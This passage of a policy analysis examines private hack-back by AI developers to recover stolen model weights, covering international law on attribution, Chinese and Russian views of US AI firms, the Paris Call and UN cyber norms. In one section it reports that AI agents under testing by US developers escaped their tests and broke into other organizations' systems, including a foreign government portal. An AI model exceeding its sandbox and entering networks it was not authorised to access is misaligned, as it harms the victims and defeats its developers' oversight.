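The justification is weaker still for the August 2026 programme, which targets criminals who by definition are not simply part of a state. The US could argue that the state hosting them had failed in its duty of due diligence, but it has questioned whether that duty is binding. *The White House Authorized Private Hack-Back* notes that the public text doesn't specify the government's legal justification.

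The rival state faces the same limits. If the US was legally responsible for the deletion, and the deletion was unlawful, the rival could take countermeasures against the US. If it wrongly blamed the US for what a developer had done alone, its countermeasure could itself be illegal. It could avoid that risk with an unfriendly but lawful response that doesn't require legal attribution, such as expelling diplomats or banning the developer's products.

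Critics question how much these rules affect what governments do. In 2018, Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany, two Israeli legal scholars, compared the Tallinn rules with 11 cyber operations and found that states' conduct gave limited support to some key rules.

### How much proof does a state need?

Chen and colleagues describe the prevailing view as a sliding scale for the standard of proof, in which a state needs better evidence for a more severe response. The standards courts use range from merely indicative evidence, through "more likely than not" and "clear and convincing", to proof beyond reasonable doubt.

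In the earlier example, Chinese investigators thought it 86 percent likely that an intruder in an AI company's network worked for the US government. That would satisfy "more likely than not" but fall well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt, although lawyers don't attach official percentages to these standards. It might support a diplomatic protest, but it would be a poor basis for disabling American computers, because there would be about a one in seven chance of blaming the wrong party.

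States also do not have to show their evidence. According to Chen and colleagues, no government that has published its legal position accepts a legal duty to disclose evidence when it makes a public accusation.

The two halves of the group disagree about illegally obtained evidence. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain swept mines in Albanian waters without permission. The International Court of Justice condemned this but still used what the British had found. The European members conclude that a state may rely on such evidence but remains responsible for how it was obtained. The Chinese members think that good faith should normally rule it out, even as support for a public accusation. If Beijing took the same view, files that a developer had taken from a Chinese network would do little to persuade it that the company there had committed theft.

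### How Washington treats Chinese contractors

In March 2025 the US Justice Department announced charges against eight employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security. Prosecutors alleged that i-Soon sometimes hacked on the orders of China's two security ministries and sometimes on its own initiative, hoping to sell them the results. It allegedly charged about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it hacked.

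Under Article 8, a hack that a ministry ordered would be China's own act, but one that i-Soon began by itself would not be. That holds even if a ministry later bought the emails, because benefiting from an act is not the same as adopting it. The prosecutors did not need to make this distinction, since they were charging individuals under US criminal law, and American officials presented both kinds of hacking as part of China's state hacking.

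This reasoning is sensible for a company whose main customers are intelligence agencies. But a foreign government could also apply it to an American firm in the August 2026 programme, or to a developer that sells its models to the Pentagon and later hacks for its own purposes.

### Russia accuses Apple

On June 1, 2023, Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) said it had uncovered an American spying operation on several thousand iPhones. Some belonged to people at foreign embassies in Russia. The FSB claimed the operation showed Apple's close cooperation with the NSA. Apple replied that it had never worked with any government to put a back door into its products.

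Good evidence of the hacking came the same day, when the Russian security company Kaspersky reported that someone had infected its employees' iPhones through invisible messages that worked without a click. But Kaspersky did not say who was responsible or accuse Apple of helping. It later found that the attackers had exploited an undocumented feature of Apple's chips. That might suggest inside knowledge, but skilled attackers could also have discovered the feature themselves.

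The FSB published nothing showing that Apple had cooperated. Two years earlier, Russia had told the UN that states should not publicly blame each other for such incidents "without supplying necessary technical evidence", as Chen and colleagues record.

Several Russian government bodies told their staff that summer to stop using iPhones for work. The accusation may not have been the main cause, since Kremlin officials had received similar instructions in March. Still, the case shows that a government may publicly link a US technology company to US intelligence because someone used the company's product. A developer whose own engineers had broken into a Russian network would give the FSB much stronger grounds for such an accusation.

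### "Cyber privateering licenses"

Chinese state media condemned the August 2026 programme within days. In Global Times, Xiao Xinguang, chief software architect of the Chinese security company Antiy, called it an attempt to issue "cyber privateering licenses". He said some American companies had long helped US intelligence agencies with offensive operations and that Washington was now doing this openly. He predicted more American companies would attack other countries while "posing as non-state actors".

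On the last charge, Xiao has a point about individual operations, if not about the programme as a whole. The memorandum says openly that the companies act for the government, but its surveillance operations are covert, and an investigator who found the intruder would see no sign of the contract.

Xiao's company publicly accuses American hackers, and he was speaking to a party-run newspaper that wanted to rebut a New York Times report, so he is not a neutral source. The report had suggested that the programme would make the US more like China and Russia, whose spy agencies have long used contract hackers. Xiao's comments are not a legal claim by the Chinese government, but a Chinese reader who accepts them has little reason to believe that any American company hacks independently of its government.

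### Did anyone blame Washington for the AI agents?

In 2026, AI agents that US developers were testing or training broke into other organizations' systems. The intrusion at Hugging Face is the best known, but OpenAI's breach of an Australian government portal is more relevant here because the victim was a foreign state.

Under the articles, the portal breach would not be an American act unless US officials had instructed or controlled it, and there is no known evidence that they did. An agent that strays outside a test is not following even its developer's instructions. Chen and colleagues warn that autonomous systems complicate attribution by obscuring the human decisions behind an act, but here no human decided on the breach, which makes state responsibility harder to establish.

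A limited search found no detailed account of Australia's response, and no statement by any government, including Australia's, holding the US government responsible for these intrusions. Governments may have complained in private. If they did treat the break-ins as a matter for the companies, that is what one would expect from the law.

Expecting the same from a rival would be risky. Australia is a US ally and shares intelligence with it, so Australian officials can ask their American counterparts what happened and have good reason to believe the answer. They can also expect OpenAI to cooperate with an investigation. A rival state would have less access to the facts and more to gain from accusing the US government.

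The two governments would also start with different suspicions. Suppose Australian officials think that only one in 20 American intruders in their networks works for the US government. Evidence that is three times as likely if a company acted alone would lower their estimate to about 2 percent. In the earlier example, evidence of the same strength lowered the Chinese investigators' estimate from 19 in 20 to 86 percent.

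The intrusions would also differ in intent. If an agent escapes from a test and enters a network, its developer can apologize and share the logs. But a search for stolen weights would be deliberate, and the logs would show that people chose to enter the network.

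## Do rival states see frontier AI developers as arms of the US government?

Chinese officials have good reason to think that frontier AI developers work closely with the US government, and they publicly describe some American models as a threat. A limited search found no official Chinese or Russian statement that goes further and calls a frontier developer an arm of the US government. But if a developer broke into a Chinese network, Chinese officials would first interpret the intrusion through what they already believed about the company, long before any lawyer applied the legal tests of state control.

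### Contracts and classified networks

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept, an American news site, later sued for the records and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting", and that the military now runs tools based on these prototypes on its classified networks. A Cambridge researcher told him that engineers were "working in lockstep with the department of war".

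A companion article, Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), reports that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". The request doesn't show what OpenAI delivered, but a foreign intelligence officer would probably remember it.

On May 1, 2026 the Pentagon announced further agreements to use AI on its classified networks. The agreements involved eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). An official said that some companies had yet to sign formal contracts. Google's agreement reportedly allows use for "any lawful government purpose", according to Telegraph India's *Pentagon signs deals with top AI firms for classified networks*. OpenAI has said that the military won't use its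 technology for mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions or directing autonomous weapons, but none of those limits clearly rules out hacking a foreign network.

Chinese readers could learn about these deals from news reports of the Pentagon's own statement. Sina's *美国防部与7家AI公司达成协议* (2026) carried one such wire report, which included the Pentagon's aim of turning the US military into an "AI-first" force.

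TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reports that American forces also used Claude, a frontier model, during the conflict with Iran and in the operation against Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Claude had been one of the few models available for classified work, mostly through a platform run by the defense contractor Palantir.

### People, testing and restricted models

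Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, four months after he stepped down as head of the NSA and Cyber Command. China says the NSA broke into its National Time Service Center while he ran the agency. If Chinese investigators traced an intrusion to OpenAI, they would have trouble ignoring the connection, even though retired generals often join American company boards and a director doesn't take orders from his former employer.

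In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve to advise it part-time. They included Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and a former head of research at OpenAI. In September 2026 the Pentagon made Elon Musk one of three leaders of Project Meridian, which will recommend ways for the US to keep its military advantage. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* reports that three watchdog groups have sued over the project's secrecy.

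Model testing creates a weaker tie. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a US government institute test their major new models before and after release. The institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department and aims to find dangers in the models. Britain has a similar institute. Still, government testers learn how well a model can hack before the public does, and a rival state could suspect them of telling the intelligence agencies.

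Restricted cyber models look more suspicious from abroad because their developers decide who gets them. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding security flaws, to a consortium called Project Glasswing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point* names American companies including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase as members. In May 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber as a limited preview for defenders (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). The same month Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" that officials were handling across the government. He was talking about finding and patching flaws, but anyone who finds a flaw in widely used software can report it or exploit it, and Beijing can't see which the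 US government does.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The best evidence that developers are independent is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. According to the company's court petition, as summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy and that September insisted on "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then dropped every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Michael described wider restrictions in a CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), complaining that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development.

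On February 27, 2026, the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk, a label previously used for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

| | District court, San Francisco | Court of appeals, Washington |
|---|---|---|
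| Date of ruling | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Source of risk under the law | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Result | Anthropic won on four of five claims | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |
| Designation in late November | Blocked | In force |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin called the designation "illegal and baseless" and found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism (Mondaq, *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*). The judges in Washington applied the broader law, which does not require bad intentions. They accepted that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude to refuse national security work (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Defense contractors therefore can't use Claude in Pentagon work, but the ruling doesn't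 bar it from the rest of the government.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the administration urged the court on November 18 to refuse, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. A limited search found no decision by late November. Michael said on November 20 that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk.

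A quarrel like this would be hard to stage. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, and a US court has accepted that the company might stop its model from doing what the military wants. Anthropic also doesn't need the Pentagon's money. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, about 400 times the maximum value of its 2025 contract.

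But the dispute is less reassuring from Beijing's perspective. Anthropic says its two remaining restrictions protected Americans from surveillance and kept Claude out of autonomous weapons. Neither would stop the US from using Claude to spy on a Chinese company. CNBC also reported that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. And a foreign official may pay more attention to the punishment than to Anthropic's refusal, since the government blacklisted the company and then signed agreements with its competitors.

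### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, four days after the appeals court's ruling, Anthropic joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord commits the companies to internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding".

A voluntary accord is some evidence that these companies are independent, because a government that controlled them could give them instructions. A company's quarrel with one department is also weak evidence about its relations with the rest of the government. The Pentagon was removing Anthropic's products from its systems in the same month that the company signed an accord with the president.

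### What China's spy chief wrote

The most senior Chinese statement about American models comes from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who heads China's main civilian intelligence agency. In an article published on September 13, 2026 in China Cyberspace, the journal of the country's internet regulator, he listed six risks from AI, beginning with its threat to political security. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), a Spanish version of a New York Times article, calls the article the most detailed and senior account so far of how Beijing sees the dangers of AI.

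Chen named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber under his second risk, a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber offense and defense. He wrote that the two models mark a point at which AI makes finding vulnerabilities and developing malware much more efficient, bringing serious risks to China's critical infrastructure (Stan, 2026, *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*). He gave no example of an attack, and Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that he did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

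Chen also warned that foreign intelligence agencies could use AI for large-scale espionage. In the passages journalists have quoted, he doesn't say that Anthropic or OpenAI works for those agencies. He wrote that "some countries and organizations" can now find vulnerabilities quickly and in large numbers, a phrase that could refer to a company acting alone as easily as to the NSA. The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US and four other English-speaking countries, similarly warned in June 2026 that frontier models could reshape hacking within months.

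Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, thinks the article shows that China sees foreign AI models as an active threat. That is a reasonable reading, but China could see the models as a threat without seeing their developers as arms of the US government. A government could fear Mythos, for example, because criminals might get hold of it.

### Newspapers, security firms and Russia

Some people who don't speak for the Chinese government make harsher claims. Xiao Xinguang, for example, charged in Global Times that some American companies have long helped US intelligence agencies with offensive operations. The party controls newspapers like Global Times, so their articles show what it is willing to let readers believe. But these articles don't commit Beijing to anything, and officials can ignore them when they want better relations.

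Chinese military journals would be a better guide to what the armed forces think, because officers write in them partly for one another. A limited search found no article in these journals, and no Chinese academic study, that discusses whether frontier developers act for the US government. It also found no official Russian statement about a frontier developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The closest Russian parallel is the FSB's 2023 claim that Apple worked closely with the NSA, which suggests that Moscow would make such an accusation on thin evidence.

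### Washington says much the same about Chinese laboratories

American officials treat Chinese AI companies with similar suspicion. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on a trade blacklist and said the company was helping to modernize China's military. That June a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and was named more than 150 times in military procurement records. The September 2026 advisory on distillation claimed only that Beijing was probably aware of the practice.

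A Chinese analyst who judged OpenAI by the standard applied to DeepSeek would find a military contract, work on classified networks and a former NSA director on the board. On that evidence, OpenAI looks at least as close to the US government as DeepSeek does to China's.

Chinese and US laws on helping intelligence agencies differ less than Americans often suppose. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organization to support intelligence work. US law imposes no duty that broad, and Anthropic could take the Pentagon to court and win, which is hard to imagine a Chinese laboratory doing. But US intelligence agencies can legally compel American communications companies to help them spy on foreigners abroad. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed the NSA collecting data from Google, Microsoft and Apple in this way. A right to refuse that mainly protects Americans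 therefore does little to reassure someone in Beijing.

Chen's own work may also influence what he expects of Washington. The Turkish magazine Ekonomist, in *Çin'in gizli çip operasyonu deşifre oldu*, relays a New York Times report that his ministry has secretly helped Chinese companies obtain advanced AI chips for at least two years, through a team that reports directly to him. The report relies on industry officials and may be wrong. If it is right, Chen could easily assume that the CIA covertly helps American AI companies too.

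### What statements can reveal about beliefs

Chen's article is weak evidence of what he privately believes. He was arguing for tighter party control of AI, which would probably give his ministry more power, and he published 11 days before Xi Jinping was due to meet Trump in Washington. Both gave him reasons to make American models sound dangerous. However, Chinese leaders might say less than they believe. If Beijing declared that OpenAI was part of the US military, Chinese leaders would be under pressure to act on the claim, perhaps at a time when they wanted talks.

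China's actions are usually better evidence of its views than its statements, because actions take money and effort. *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), a trade press article, describes security firms and state-run universities building AI agents and training specialists to counter models like Mythos. *Șeful serviciilor secrete din China se teme că AI poate amenința puterea* (Dima, 2026) reports that China's industry ministry warned in July 2026 of security risks in some versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. These efforts suggest that the fear of such models is real. But a country would need the same defenses against criminals with a powerful model, so the efforts don't show whether anyone in Beijing thinks that Washington directs Anthropic.

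A more useful test would be whether China treats the developers differently. If officials cared about Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, they might trust the company a little more than OpenAI, which kept its military contract. But six months after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, Chen named its model alongside OpenAI's as a sign of the same danger. This is only weak evidence that China treats the companies alike, because Chen was writing about what the models can do, and Anthropic's court case doesn't affect Mythos's capabilities.

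### Would the dispute matter in a crisis?

If Chinese investigators found someone searching an AI company's network for Claude's weights, they would probably suspect Anthropic or the US government. Anthropic could point to its lawsuits as proof that it doesn't take orders from the Pentagon.

In the earlier example, the investigators ended with odds of 19 to 3, or 86 percent, that the intruder worked for the US government. Suppose the dispute doubles the odds that the developer acted alone. The odds of government involvement fall to 19 to 6, or 76 percent. The dispute would have to multiply the odds that the developer acted alone by more than six to make the two explanations equally likely. These numbers are also invented, but they suggest that the dispute would change the minds only of investigators who already had some doubt.

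Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon probably shouldn't count for much, because it is about weapons and the surveillance of Americans. The two have no known disagreement about Chinese companies that steal American technology. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of illicit distillation, and it says it shares intelligence with the US authorities. If a Chinese company stole Claude's weights, Anthropic and the US government would both want the stolen copies deleted, so the investigators would have good reason to expect the two to cooperate.

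The lawsuits would be more persuasive than a denial written after the intrusion, because they were public long before anyone needed an excuse. A developer without such a record, such as OpenAI, would have less evidence to offer. But Chinese leaders in a crisis might have only hours to decide, and their advice would come largely from the security services. Chen's ministry would be unlikely to emphasize a San Francisco court ruling in its briefing.

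## What have states and companies agreed about private hack-back?

In 2021 the United States endorsed the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a declaration whose supporters say they will act against private hack-back. The commitment is voluntary, like most of what states and companies have agreed on the subject. It covers only hacking for private purposes, so it may not cover a company that hacks on a government's orders.

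### Principle 8 of the Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call on November 12, 2018. Its supporters say they are willing to work together on nine principles. The eighth is to "take steps to prevent non-State actors, including the private sector, from hacking-back" when they act "for their own purposes or those of other non-State actors". Non-state actors are people and organizations outside government.

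This commits supporters to very little. They don't promise to pass a law, prosecute anyone or report on what they have done, and the text does not define hacking-back. A country that already bans unauthorized access to computers, as the US does, could claim to comply without doing anything new.

Another principle is that supporters should prevent the online theft of trade secrets and other intellectual property for competitive advantage. If a rival AI company stole a developer's model weights, the theft would fit this description well. The Paris Call therefore opposes both the theft and any hacking back by the developer, but it offers the developer no remedy.

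The German Marshall Fund's *The Paris Call and Activating Global Cyber Norms* lists 79 states, 688 companies (including Google and Microsoft) and 374 civil society groups as supporters of the Paris Call. China and Russia have not joined, so if the US let a developer hack into a Chinese company, it would be breaking a commitment it had made to other countries, not to China.

The first Trump administration declined to sign the Paris Call. Vice President Kamala Harris announced US support in Paris in November 2021, according to Axios' *U.S. joins global cybersecurity partnership ignored by Trump* (2021), and the European Union joined at the same time. In *The United States Supports the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace*, State Department spokesman Price (2021) presented the decision as part of renewed engagement with other countries. It is unclear whether the second Trump administration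 still supports the Call. The August 2026 programme does not settle the question, because it lets companies hack abroad only under federal direction.

### How the technology industry draws the line

The Cybersecurity Tech Accord is a coalition of technology companies that began in 2018, with Microsoft and Facebook among its first members, and later grew to more than 140. Its members promised to protect their customers everywhere and not to help governments launch cyberattacks on innocent citizens and businesses. *No Hacking Back* (2020), the coalition's guide to principle 8 of the Paris Call, defines hacking back, which the Paris Call does not.

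The guide defines hack-back as gaining unauthorized access, after an attack, to steal data or otherwise harm the attacker. Its examples go further and include looking around a machine that the attacker controls, even if the machine belongs to an unwitting victim. By that standard, a developer that entered the staging server would be hacking back even if it changed nothing there. The guide treats beacons as acceptable.

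Under the guide, an action is not hack-back if the company has legal authority for it, such as a court order to take down a botnet. This works well when the computers are in the court's own country, but the guide does not explain whose authority counts when they are abroad. A company in the August 2026 programme would have permission from the US government but not from the country whose network it entered, and each government could use the guide to support its own view.

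The Cybersecurity Tech Accord also argues that companies allowed to hack back would probably pursue weak, easily identified groups and leave the most dangerous ones alone. That is plausible for most companies, but a frontier AI developer might pursue the most dangerous groups, because only a thief with a great deal of computing power could make full use of the developer's model weights.

The guide is partly lobbying. It opposes hack-back, but it also calls for governments not to restrict lawful active defense and to leave room for new security methods. Members of the group behind the guide sell some of these methods.

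### A stricter norm from the Global Commission

The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an independent group of experts and former officials, proposed a broader ban in November 2018. Under its proposed norm, or shared standard of behavior, "non-state actors should not engage in offensive cyber operations" and states should prevent and respond to such operations. The commission's *Additional Note to the Norm Against Offensive Cyber Operations by Non-State Actors* (2018) names hack-back as an example.

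Under the note, an operation is offensive if the defender acts outside its own network, whatever the defender's intention. The norm would therefore apply even to a developer that only wanted to retrieve its own file. The note would reserve offensive measures for states, and it treats a company that acts for a state as the state's agent. Governments could therefore still use contractors, but they would be answerable for the results.

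The Commission had no power to bind anyone. Its norm is a recommendation, although a clearer one than principle 8.

### What the UN norms cover

Experts from 20 governments negotiated eleven voluntary norms and recommended them in a report that the United Nations (2015) published. China, Russia and the United States all accepted the norms. None of the eleven mentions hack-back. The closest is norm (c), under which states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts" online.

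The report discusses proxies separately, in its chapter on international law. It says states "must not use proxies" to commit internationally wrongful acts and "should seek to ensure" that non-state actors don't commit such acts from their territory. The change from "must" to "should" matters because the experts treated a state's use of proxies as a question of legal obligation, but asked states only to try to control private groups. The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace overstates the report by citing it as support for a binding duty of due diligence, since norm (c) is expressly voluntary.

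A second group of experts explained norm (c) in a 2021 UN report. A state that learns of a wrongful operation coming from or passing through its territory should take reasonable and feasible steps to end it. The state does not have to monitor everything on its networks. The victim state should notify that state, which should acknowledge the notice. Acknowledging the notice doesn't mean accepting the accusation.

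If Chinese officials find that a developer in Virginia is searching a data center in Shanghai, the 2021 guidance says they should tell the US government before drawing conclusions. The US government should then reply, investigate and do what it reasonably can to stop the search. The guidance also repeats that an operation's apparent origin may not be enough to attribute it to a state.

However, norm (c) might not apply to private hack-back. If the developer acted on its own, its search would not be attributable to a state and so would not strictly be an internationally wrongful act. The 2021 report refers to non-state actors committing internationally wrongful acts, so the phrase probably covers acts that would be wrongful if a state committed them. That reading is more sensible, but a government that wanted to avoid acting could rely on the narrower one.

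During the UN talks, one submission proposed explicitly asking states to restrain private actors, in wording close to principle 8. It argued that the eleven agreed norms already implied this. Those norms have not changed.

### The 2025 report and the permanent mechanism

A UN working group open to all member states adopted its final report by consensus on July 11, 2025. The report, reproduced in the United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2025), reaffirms the eleven norms and norm (c) in particular. It adds a concern about the growing market in hacking tools, warning that their spread could contribute to "unintentional escalation". It leaves several governments' proposals for new norms to later discussion.

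UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026), a review from the UN's disarmament research institute, highlights two of the group's practical achievements: a worldwide directory of government contacts for cyber incidents and an agreement to set up a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. After a hack-back, officials who found an American intruder could use the directory to quickly ask Washington about it. But states have given mixed feedback on how well the directory works, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*.

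The Global Mechanism held its first substantive session in New York from July 20 to 24, 2026. Its two thematic groups, one on policy and one on helping countries build their defenses, are due to meet from December 7 to 11. A conference will review its work every five years.

Governments disagree about whether the UN Global Mechanism should write new rules. Russia used the July session to call for legally binding agreements (NAMIB, *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced*, 2026). Digital Watch reports that most countries oppose a new binding instrument and that many want to carry out the existing norms first. States have also argued over who should choose the chairs of the thematic groups. Global Partners Digital (2026) warns that the forum could stall if its members interpret consensus as unanimity. Under that interpretation, an explicit norm against hack-back would need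 the support of both the United States and China.

### The UN cybercrime convention

The UN Convention against Cybercrime would have more direct consequences for a developer's employees, because it is a criminal law treaty. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi on October 25, 2025. More than 60 states signed at the ceremony, including China and Russia but not the United States. It will take effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification and will bind only the states that ratify it.

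Article 7 requires each party to criminalize intentional access to a computer system "without right". A party may narrow the offense, for example by requiring that the intruder got past a security measure or meant to obtain data. Other articles cover deleting or altering data. The convention makes no exception for victims pursuing stolen files.

Older law already creates much of this risk. The Budapest Convention of 2001, which the United States has ratified, contains a similar offense, and most countries ban unauthorized access anyway. But China and Russia never joined it, so the new treaty could give them a legal basis to request extradition from many more countries.

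Suppose an engineer in Virginia searches the data center in Shanghai and then goes on vacation in a third country. If China and that country have both ratified the convention, China could ask for her extradition. The conduct must be a crime in both countries, and unauthorized access almost certainly would be. The third country could refuse if it had substantial grounds to believe that China wanted to punish her for her nationality or political opinions. It might also refuse for diplomatic reasons, but her employer could not count on a refusal on either ground.

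Permission from the US government would not necessarily protect her, because a Chinese court would decide under Chinese law whether she had a right to enter a computer in China. The convention also states that it does not entitle one party to carry out, on another party's territory, functions reserved for that other party's authorities.

The same kind of treaty can also help a victim, because stealing weights is illegal access too. If the staging server were in a country that had joined the Budapest Convention, the FBI could ask that country to preserve the server's logs before the thieves wiped them. This would be a lawful substitute for step 3, although the developer would have to wait for two governments to act.

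### The Pall Mall code and hackers for hire

A developer that decided to hack back might hire a specialist firm instead of using its own staff. Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to deal with the market for hacking tools and services. According to the Paris Peace Forum, 25 states took part in the launch.

In April 2025 the process produced a voluntary code of practice for states. The code covers how governments regulate, buy and use commercial hacking tools, and it calls for oversight and accountability. It does not try to abolish the market, because many governments are customers. A state that followed the code would have reason to examine a firm that sold hack-back services to private victims of hacking, and would also have to supervise its own contractors, including any in a scheme like the August 2026 programme.

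The Cybersecurity Tech Accord expects that allowing private hack-back would expand the market for hackers for hire, and that some customers would use those hackers' skills for crime. The Paris Peace Forum (2023) also treated principle 8 as relevant to cyber-mercenaries.

### Does a government's order change the answer?

| Commitment | Standing | Developer acting alone | Company directed by its government |
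|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call, principle 8 | Voluntary | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Tech Accord guide | Industry guidance | Covered | Not hack-back if legally authorized |
| Global Commission norm | Expert recommendation | Covered | Treated as the state's own operation |
| UN reports of 2015 and 2021 | Norms voluntary; existing law still binding | Unclear | Covered if the operation is internationally wrongful |
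| UN Convention against Cybercrime | Binding once in force, on states that ratify it | A crime | Probably a crime where the server is |

Whether Principle 8 applies depends on whose purposes the hacking serves, which may not be those of whoever ordered it. Tom Graves's bill would have let victims hack back to protect themselves, which is clearly a private purpose. A letter of marque is harder to classify because the government would commission the holder, but a traditional privateer also hunted ships for his own profit. Contractors in the August 2026 programme earn money too, but so do soldiers, so payment alone can't make the purpose private.

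The difficult case is an operation that serves both public and private purposes. Suppose a developer gives a participating company the address of the staging server, the company proposes a search, and two federal officials approve it. The US government could say the purpose is law enforcement. A French diplomat could reply that the main beneficiary is a private company trying to protect its most valuable product. The text of the Paris Call supports both arguments, and it has no court to decide between them.

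The limit in principle 8 was probably deliberate, because governments that use contractors for cyber operations were unlikely to sign a ban on the practice. As a result, the Paris Call does least to discourage private hacking done for a government. Under the UN reports, such an operation must still comply with international law, but the US government could argue that a covert search does.

### Do voluntary norms restrain anyone?

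Supporters of norms argue that norms work without penalties because they establish what other governments will expect. The Strategist's *Eight norms for stability in cyberspace* compares private hack-back to privateering, which states supported until they found the risk of escalation too high. US history partly supports the comparison, since the United States gave up privateering in practice without joining the Paris Declaration of 1856. But that declaration was a treaty, and governments increasingly had navies that could replace privateers. There is no equally good replacement for private hackers' skills, which is one reason governments hire them.

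More recent behavior is hard to interpret. Google supports the Paris Call and has promised that its disruption unit won't break into foreign networks, but US criminal law already forbids that. In August 2026, the White House chose not to let victims hack back on their own. Respect for principle 8 could explain the decision, but so could concern about liability or losing control of operations.

The case that norms are too weak is easier to document. The Paris Call has no penalties, and US policy toward it changed with the administration. The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace called in its final report for holding violators accountable, according to its *GCSC Fact Sheet*, but could not do so itself.

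Norms probably influence governments more than they influence a company whose model weights have just been stolen. The company's lawyers would worry much more about prison terms under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act than about principle 8 of the Paris Call. But officials who write a new law or approve an operation have to defend it to allies. If an American company broke into a server in Germany or Japan, which both support the Paris Call, the German or Japanese government could ask the US government to honor its public commitment. US officials would find that harder to dismiss than a complaint from China, which never signed.

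## Do cyber operations provoke escalation between states?

Publicly known cyber operations have rarely provoked escalation between states. Victims usually respond with accusations, sanctions or hacking of their own, and almost never with force. Results from surveys and war games are mostly consistent with this pattern, although some participants choose force more readily than governments have. Nearly all of this evidence concerns hacking by states, armed groups or individuals rather than companies.

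### Twenty years of hacking between rivals

The political scientists Ryan Maness, Brandon Valeriano and colleagues maintain the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID), which records hacking between pairs of rival states. They work from public sources, attach a news article and a technical report to each incident, and check one another's coding. One incident can include many attacks if they belong to the same operation. Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, in which the researchers introduced version 2.0 of the dataset, reports 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020. The numbers in the last column below are calculated from the percentages.

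| Type of incident | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | 61% | 264 |
| Disruption, such as knocking a website offline | 28% | 121 |
| Degradation, such as destroying data or equipment | 10.7% | 46 |

The researchers also rate each incident's severity from 1, for probing a network, to 10, for an attack that directly causes mass death. A few incidents are rated 5 or 6, and none is rated higher.

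Only 2.8 percent of the incidents led the victim to make a concession. In the previous version of the dataset, which had 266 incidents, the share was 4.5 percent. Both figures work out at about 12 concessions, so the 167 incidents added since then included hardly any. This is evidence about coercion, not escalation, but the two are related because an attack that does too little harm to make a government give in is usually also too minor to make it go to war.

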